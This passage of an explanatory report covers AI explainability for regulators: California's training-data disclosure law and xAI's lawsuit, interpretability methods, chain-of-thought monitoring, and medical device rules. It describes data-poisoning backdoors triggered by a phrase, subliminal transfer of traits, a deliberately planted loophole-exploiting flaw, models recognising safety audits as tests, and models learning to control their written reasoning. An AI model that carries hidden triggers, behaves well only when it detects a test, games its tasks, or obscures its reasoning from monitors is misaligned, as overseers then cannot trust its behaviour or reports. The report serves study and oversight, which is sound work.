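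xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its arguments that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also objects that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge did not declare the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

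xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law therefore remains in force. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. In January, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the state had not yet enforced it.

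Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports xAI's complaint that the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. But a summary of training data reveals much less than the documents themselves, and how much it reveals depends on how finely the developer must describe its sources.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on, which would let people find out about particular items. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that nobody could comply, because the necessary information often does not exist. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete list, since a developer would have to establish who owns the rights to billions of documents. It is a weaker objection to requiring answers to individual requests, because the journalist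 already knows she owns her article and the developer would only have to search for it.

### What a summary can do

Copyright holders can use training data summaries to start checking whether a developer used their work. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. She may learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

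A summary can show that a developer used personal information, and a data protection authority can then ask what kind and on what legal basis. But the translator cannot learn from the summary whether the data include anything about her.

Summaries of training data are least informative about how representative the data are. A developer can truthfully report that it used "public web pages in English" without knowing how many of them discuss self-employment, or how many of those describe a refusal. It would have to count these pages to answer the supervisor.

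A summary of the training data is unlikely to explain a particular output. The same summary applies to every answer the model gives, so it cannot explain why the assistant advised employees well and freelancers badly. "It learned from web pages" is an even broader explanation than "coloured" was in the pigeon example.

### What inspectors can miss by reading the data

Someone with access to every training document could still overlook the cause of a model's behaviour, because a tiny amount of data can have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch on text that included planted documents. These were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were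 not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If they were of average length, an inspector who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one. Ordinary tests would probably miss the behaviour too, because the models wrote normally when the phrase was absent. In fine-tuning, the number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

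Given these results, a regulator who wants to find deliberate tampering cannot rely on a sample of the data or a summary of its largest sources. But the results do not mean that 250 stories about freelancers could explain the bank's problem. The model learned a response to a phrase from the planted documents, and nothing else in the data contradicted that response, whereas ordinary text contains plenty of other evidence about freelancers and loans.

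Sometimes the training documents that caused a behaviour look harmless even to a reader who has found them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in 2026.

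The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, and the traits in the study were simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues produced some of their results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the procedure, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation against those results. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language, unlike most of the number sequences, carried a trait between different kinds of model.

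Providers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so a regulator should ask which model generated each dataset and what was known about that model's behaviour. That record could reveal a risk that reading the data would not. Researchers are also developing ways to detect the transfer of traits from one model to another. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detected and prevented this transfer without making the student model worse at its task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) describes how to identify a hidden trait from the changes fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without access to the training data.

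## Explaining behaviour by neurons, features and circuits

Even when a model's training data is missing or looks harmless, the weights still hold whatever the model learned from it. Researchers with access to the weights can search them for the link between self-employment and loan refusals. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

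### Why single neurons explain little

For every token a network reads, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The obvious way to explain a network is to find out what makes each neuron active, which worked for some neurons in early image models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a car detector that responded when wheel detectors below it were active. Anthropic researchers then tried the same approach on language models. They found a few clear cases, but most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

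Amodei's explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. An invented network with two neurons could represent three concepts this way:

| Concept in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tax returns | 0 | 1.0 |
| Football | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron A is active for text about self-employment and text about football, so an investigator looking only at that neuron could not tell which topic the text was about. The pattern across neuron A and a second neuron is more informative.

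A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such patterns. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df, chosen to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, f gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations from those features. Training sets the numbers in W, b and D, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

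Suppose both neurons have an activation of 0.7. The autoencoder could reconstruct this from the football feature at strength 1, or from the self-employment and tax-return features at 0.7 each. The autoencoder would use the football feature because its total strength is 1, compared with 1.4 for the other two combined. That would be a mistake if the text were about a freelancer's tax return.

People or another AI model label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Failing to find a feature for a concept therefore does not show that the model lacks that concept.

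Feature labels can also mislead. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn of absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to some examples of its own concept. This can happen when a more specific feature responds to them instead. At the bank, a "self-employment" feature might stay inactive when a customer writes "freelance translator", and a supervisor monitoring that feature would miss her case.

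### Testing whether a component matters

A feature that is active whenever the assistant discourages someone may still have no effect on the advice. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature's strength. In a public demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Activation patching is a way to search for the components that matter. Researchers make the same kind of swap as in an interchange intervention, but repeat it for many components and compare the results. Lan and colleagues give the usual score for a component k:

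Δ(k) = F(run on x′ with k's activity copied from the run on x) − F(ordinary run on x′)

F is some measure of the output. For the bank, x could be a self-employed customer's question, x′ the same question from someone with a permanent job, and F the probability that the assistant advises against applying. Suppose F is 0.62 for x and 0.04 for x′, with these invented results:

| Activity copied into the permanent-job run | F | Δ |
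|---|---|---|
| Self-employment feature | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Loan-refusal feature | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Politeness feature | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first two features may be part of the circuit behind the bad advice. The researcher should remove each one from the proposed circuit and check whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour less well without it.

Lan and colleagues point out that small choices, such as how to measure the output, can change the ranking of components. The copied activity may also create a combination that never arises in normal use, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal behaviour.

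### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to trace a commercial model's processing from prompt to output. In one example, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out the state first or had memorised the answer.

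The researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of most of its neurons. They kept the original parts that move information between words, and added error terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer, discarded the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

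In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one, so the model used both reasoning and a shortcut.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the diagram's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features in the Dallas run with California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

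This is strong evidence that the Texas features helped produce that answer. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the activity in earlier layers at chosen values during each test, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, and a regulator who receives a report like this should look for those changes first.

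The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Results can also differ between similar prompts. The researchers found features for the rhyme word present before the model began the line in only about half of the rhyming poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme or the tool may have missed the features, and the researchers could not tell which.

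The bank's problem would be harder to trace than the Dallas example, because that trace explained one word and the assistant's advice runs to several sentences. Orgad and colleagues list the focus on single tokens as one reason this research has had little practical effect. An investigator might start from the word where the reply turns discouraging, such as "unfortunately", but the model's earlier computation may already have determined the advice.

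Access is another obstacle, because most of these methods need the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can now trace circuits in popular open-weight models. A bank whose assistant runs on one could try this, but the translator's bank would have to ask its provider.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even with full access to a model, researchers may find more than one explanation that fits its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

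A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These procedures give identical results, and an explanation is supposed to identify the one the network uses.

The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543, and most were incompatible with one another. The ambiguity remained when the researchers started from a procedure and looked for it in the network. They tried two procedures and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

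When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. They could not count every circuit in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. They acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks and that the problem might not carry over, but they argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

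Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose one account explains the assistant's bad advice by a feature for "likely refusal" and another by a feature for "irregular income". If both correctly predict that the same edit will stop the bad advice, the provider can make the edit without deciding between them. But a court needs to know which account is true if it has to decide whether the model treats self-employment as a sign of bad character or only as a sign of uneven earnings.

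### What a provider might file

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested what this ambiguity would mean for a regulator by asking whether two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same tool would file the same explanation.

The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a standard task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. An analyst looking for the circuit behind this ability has to choose, among other things, how to disable a component, how to alter the sentence and how to score the result. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published work and fixed the plan before running the main test. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the software, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the required threshold, and the other 8,279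 produced none.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The statement named the part of the network most involved and gave the circuit's size. The table shows how often each version of the statement occurred.

| Main location | Small circuit | Medium circuit | Large circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
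| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The second most common was a small circuit in the late layers. Mahale considered three standards for accepting a statement, and even the loosest required 80% of the combinations to agree.

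Standardising the choices helps only to a limited extent. The most influential choice was the metric used to score circuits, but when Mahale compared only combinations with the same metric, 59.4% of pairs still produced different statements. The figure fell to 27.1% when Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size. A simpler statement for affected people, with only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

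The circuits described different mechanisms. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. When Mahale ran the circuits on the same examples, knowing whether one circuit got an example right gave almost no information about whether another would.

The circuits do contain some information. At equal size, statements based on them differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The headline figure also reflects an uneven sample, because one of the four metrics was meant to supply a quarter of the combinations but supplied 52% of those that survived. Most importantly, the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so by August, and nobody knows whether larger models would give more or less consistent results.

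Some disagreement is reasonable, as with SHAP and LIME, but a provider that chooses its own settings could file whichever statement suited it. Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement list all the defensible settings and report how many support it. The regulator would not have to decide which setting was right, but it would still need to check that the list was fair.

Even a stable statement of this kind would be of little use to most readers. Nobody at the bank could act on being told that a behaviour comes from the early layers. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that developers need something more specific than the fact that two layers interact.

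Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of the same task that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed it. A third study later found that both were partly right, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. In June 2026 Lan and colleagues called for shared guidelines for auditing such research. Their early suggestions include testing an explanation on new kinds of data, reporting the cases where it fails, and applying the method to a randomised network to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. They say nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it, so regulators do not yet have a standard they could adopt.

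### Finding a fault without explaining everything

Internal evidence is more useful for questions about a single tendency. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in their experiments on training with bad advice, also used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that could predict whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave broadly. Strengthening the feature produced misbehaviour, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in models that already showed it.

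This explanation has about the right amount of detail. Several kinds of bad training data had similar effects, so an explanation that named only insecure code would be too specific, as "scarlet" was for the pigeon. The feature captures what these cases have in common. A provider could check it after each round of fine-tuning and might catch a problem that its test questions missed. It would first have to confirm that the feature plays the same role in its own model.

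Amodei describes an exercise that tested whether interpretability tools help people find an unknown fault in a model. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful in an audit, but not how much they add to ordinary testing.

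Developers now use such evidence before they release a model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. In one part of the assessment, an investigator used interpretability tools to check transcripts of automated audits for signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this belief to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

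A supervisor would want to know this, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with customers, and the difference may not be visible in its replies. But cheema objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how the model's belief that it was being tested changed its behaviour, in either direction. One way to measure the effect would be to suppress the relevant features and repeat the audit.

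Monitoring a model in use requires even less explanation. A probe is a simple formula that uses a network's activations to estimate the chance that something is present, such as a false statement or a harmful request. Its users need to know how often it is wrong, but not how the network works. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice in 500 of 100,000 conversations, and a probe flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It would raise 450 correct alarms and 995 false ones, few enough for the bank's staff to review.

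A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies the fault, so it is weak evidence of a cause. Bad advice is visible in the text, so a cheaper program that reads the replies might detect it just as reliably as a probe. Probes have a clearer advantage when the problem does not show in the model's text.

### The dispute over interpretability's promise

Amodei argues for looking inside models because a deceptive model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when testing for deception. He hopes for something like a medical MRI scan, which could reveal a wide range of faults without relying on the model's replies. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years and gave Anthropic a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

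Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that nobody can compress a model that takes up terabytes into a paragraph a person could understand. If that were possible, developers could have built a far smaller model instead. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it will omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

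Critics also point to the field's record. One popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a model gave almost the same pictures after researchers had replaced parts of the network with random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

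The compression argument is a convincing objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but regulators rarely need a complete explanation. The "toxic persona" finding can be stated briefly because it concerns a single tendency. The warning about unusual cases still applies, since a model could misbehave through another feature that nobody is checking.

The two sides also disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to detect and change traits such as dishonesty. They note that an MRI scan of a brain shows which areas are active without tracing a thought neuron by neuron. A regulator could accept a comparable scan of a model as evidence of a fault without accepting any particular account of the circuit behind it.

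Amodei gives mortgage lending as an example of a use that the law blocks because nobody can explain the model's decisions. Better interpretability would help there only if someone translated its results into the facts about the applicant that a lender has to state in a refusal letter.

Developments in 2026 have given each side some support. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Mahale's results make a filed account of a circuit look unreliable, at least for one small model. But Anthropic has moved from testing internal evidence on a deliberately flawed model to using it in its audits, though it has not replaced behavioural evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from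 "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In 2025, Amodei did not want governments to require internal scans, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. That still seems sensible for rules that apply to every provider. In a single investigation, however, an authority could demand specific internal tests, because it can say which behaviour it wants explained.

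### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can read this text without examining the weights. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider monitoring this text a promising way to catch a model that intends to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that how developers build later models could remove this source of evidence.

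The reasoning behind the bank's bad advice might include the sentence "The customer is self-employed, so the bank will probably refuse." Reading it would take seconds and could point the investigator to the cause, but the sentence might not have affected the reply. To find out, a tester could replace it with "The bank accepts two years of accounts", let the model continue from there 200 times, and count the replies that advise against applying. If the count falls from 148 with the original sentence to 20, the sentence affected the advice. If it stays near 148, something else produced the advice.

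Omissions from the written reasoning are even weaker evidence of how a model reached its output. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing anything down, and a model could take a customer's employment status into account in the same way. If the model never mentioned a factor, a supervisor should not conclude from this that the factor played no part.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of why they behaved as they did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this reasoning is less informative when models can solve problems without writing down the steps or control what they write. The first ability improves as initial general training makes models better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase the second. The researchers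 call these imperfect measures, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of new models. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation were likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

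In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that greater capability must not come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise AI, because accountability depends on that scrutiny. Investigators face a practical difficulty because a test of written reasoning applies only to the model tested. If the provider wants to use its assistant's reasoning to explain a complaint, it should repeat the sentence-replacement test on the version that gave the advice, even if an earlier version passed.

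## What medical device regulators ask for

Medical device regulators ask whether a device works safely for its intended use and whether its users can handle its output properly. They rarely ask what happens inside a model. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, including the patients and users it is meant for. A program that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray for a radiologist has a different intended use from one that clears patients without a radiologist, even if both run on the same model.

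Only tests can establish whether a device is safe. Explanations matter more for using it properly, because a doctor who cannot tell when to overrule a program may act on its mistakes.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although scientists only partly understand how it relieves pain. Regulators accept such medicines because trials show what happens to people who take them. In Pearl's notation, a randomised trial estimates P(relief | do(medicine)) without identifying the steps between the medicine and the relief. A regulator could judge a diagnostic model the same way.

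The comparison works best for a model that never changes and always runs in the same conditions. A tablet made next year will contain the same drug as the tablets in the trial. But a manufacturer may retrain its model, and a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has studied these problems in its AI Airlock, a programme in which it and developers test the developers' products to find gaps in the rules. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes Octopath, which reviews images of tissue for signs of cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed.

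Software can also start to do things outside its intended use. TORTUS, another product in the programme, turns conversations between doctors and patients into notes. About 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of content outside its intended use when the safeguards were off, compared with 20% when they were on. One safeguard, against users who try to manipulate the system, worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate it.

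The comparison also assumes that devices go through trials like those for medicines, but many do not. In the United States, a manufacturer can often sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device that uses AI can be equivalent to one that does not. It must have the same intended use, raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and meet the other legal requirements. A manufacturer that cites paracetamol as a reason not to explain its model should have evidence for its device as strong as the evidence for paracetamol.

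### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

In December 2016 Congress removed some software that helps doctors make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
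- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how it arrives at recommendations. They should also describe the data behind the software and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should flag anything that might affect the recommendation, such as a missing test result. This advice applies no matter how complex or secret the software is. To avoid information overload, the FDA suggests showing the most useful information first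 and making more detail available.

A developer could follow all of this advice without mentioning the model's neurons. The doctor learns which facts about the patient mattered, how the software applied its logic to them, and whether the data came from similar patients.

The guidance includes many examples, and small differences between products can change the result.

| Software | How the FDA treats it | Why |
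|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines | Not a device, if a doctor can review the basis | It meets all four conditions |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | It gives a single result, but only one is clinically appropriate |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device | A doctor has too little time to review the basis |
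| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent |
| Plans treatment for cognitive impairment using brain scans | Device | It analyses images |

Software that reads scans is therefore a device no matter how well it explains its results. The rule on urgent decisions reflects automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they are in a hurry. The FDA used to consider urgency under the third condition and now considers it under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two of its officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

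The exemption in effect replaces the regulator's review with the doctor's. That makes sense only if doctors usually reject a bad recommendation when they can see the basis for it. The FDA says in nonbinding guidance that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis. A developer could therefore rely on a clear label without checking whether doctors who read it notice mistakes.

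### What the FDA wants to know about a device

Software that remains a device usually needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. The January 2025 draft covers what manufacturers of AI devices should submit, including a description of the model and how they developed it, managed the data and validated the device. It also covers risks, the user interface, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. An appendix includes an example of a model card, a short structured summary of a model's design and performance.

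The guidance is still a draft. It was on the second-priority list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

In the draft, regulators also ask whether a device benefits people similarly across races, ethnicities, sexes and ages. A hypothetical test of a skin cancer program shows why an overall result is not enough.

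| Patients with skin cancer | Number | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

The program misses 30% of cancers in patients with darker skin, but these patients are such a small part of the test that the overall figure hardly changes. With only 50 patients, the 70% detection rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The regulator should ask for test results from more patients with darker skin before deciding how serious the problem is.

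An explanation of one patient's result would not reveal this gap. A doctor who read about the gap on a model card would know to be careful when the program finds nothing suspicious on darker skin. To fix the program, its manufacturer would need to know what caused the gap, such as a shortage of patients with darker skin in the training data.

The FDA's views on devices that use generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants it refined. Draft guidance on generative AI is also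 one of the FDA's priorities for the year.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that had to apply again after every update might leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device must remain safe and effective, and the plan must set performance requirements. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

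UK law had no such provision while the Airlock's second phase ran, from April 2025 to March 2026. The government has since published draft regulations that would allow these plans, but only for products that an independent approved body must assess, which excludes the lowest-risk class of devices.

One Airlock project drew up a plan for changes to Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that helps write hospital discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change has its own trigger and required evidence, and a person must approve each change. A change cannot go ahead if the new version invents too many facts or leaves too much out. The plan relies on measured results, so the regulator does not need an account of the model's internal workings for these changes.

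The MHRA found that the technical type of a change does not determine how important it is. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for assessing skin lesions, explored whether a plan could phase out the step in which a clinician confirms the result. This might make the model's mistakes far more dangerous without changing the model. In another project, an update to a tool for analysing bowel cancer tissue improved its performance and left its intended purpose and risk class the same, but the developer had no clear guidance on whether this counted as a significant change.

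DeepX also asked whether a plan could let a manufacturer retrain a model if monitoring shows that it works worse on some skin tones. The manufacturer would have to show that the new version did not improve results for one group by making them worse for another. Where British data are scarce, regulators would also have to decide whether to accept data from abroad.

### What clinicians and regulators wanted in the AI Airlock

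In March 2025 the MHRA held an online workshop on explainability with people from the NHS, industry, universities and NICE, the body that issues treatment guidelines in England. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not official policy, participants thought regulators needed global explanations, clinicians needed local ones, and patients mostly wanted a clear account of how a decision about their health was made. They worried that too little detail could lead to blind trust and too much could overwhelm people. Many liked the idea of a short summary that users can expand.

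They were less sure about SHAP and LIME. These methods rely on their own models, which also need explaining, and a statistically important factor may not match how doctors reason.

The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, which extracts facts from breast cancer patients' medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes tests using 12,000 reports from a London NHS trust. A program with fixed, human-readable rules handled dates and numbers well but struggled to connect findings across reports. Language models did much better, and the final version extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy. The rule-based program was clearly worse here, although the workshop report calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. A better interpretable program might have narrowed the gap.

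OncoFlow's language model recommends treatments by searching the guidelines and quoting the relevant passages. The best version found the right passages from two major sets of guidelines 92% of the time. A doctor can compare the quoted passages with the patient's record and see whether the recommendation follows, although the quotations do not show how the model processed the case.

The developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Nobody wanted the system to hide its uncertainty. The clinicians expected more detail in high-risk or acute cases, although doctors often have the least time to read it then. The FDA, by contrast, regulates software for urgent decisions because it does not expect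 doctors to have time to check it.

Another product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions using NICE guidelines. Its answers to 436 questions contained no invented information, while ChatGPT-4o gave invented information 23 times. SmartGuideline's true rate of invented information could still be as high as about 0.7% (3 ÷ 436). It gave no answer to five questions, compared with three for ChatGPT-4o, and sometimes answered or failed to answer depending on how a question was worded. In a separate test with 19 trainee GPs, 83% rated the explainability of its answers as moderate or strong. The test did not establish how much explanation doctors need before they should trust an answer.

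These are small studies of what clinicians say they want, and people can want an explanation that does not improve their decisions. The pilot, which monitored the use of AI on 180 reports at two hospitals, also found signs that staff at one relied on it too much. Better explanations might not solve this problem, because its causes included tiredness, distraction, time pressure and differences in experience.

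A reliable product may make this worse. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, or roughly one wrong item in every 90. Someone who has checked dozens of correct items in a row may not read the next one carefully. The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor whether human review remains effective, for example by tracking how long reviewers spend and how much they edit.

The MHRA also points out that many medical devices already in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. It recommends guidance that encourages developers to match explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available, but it has not proposed that every device explain its results.

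### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

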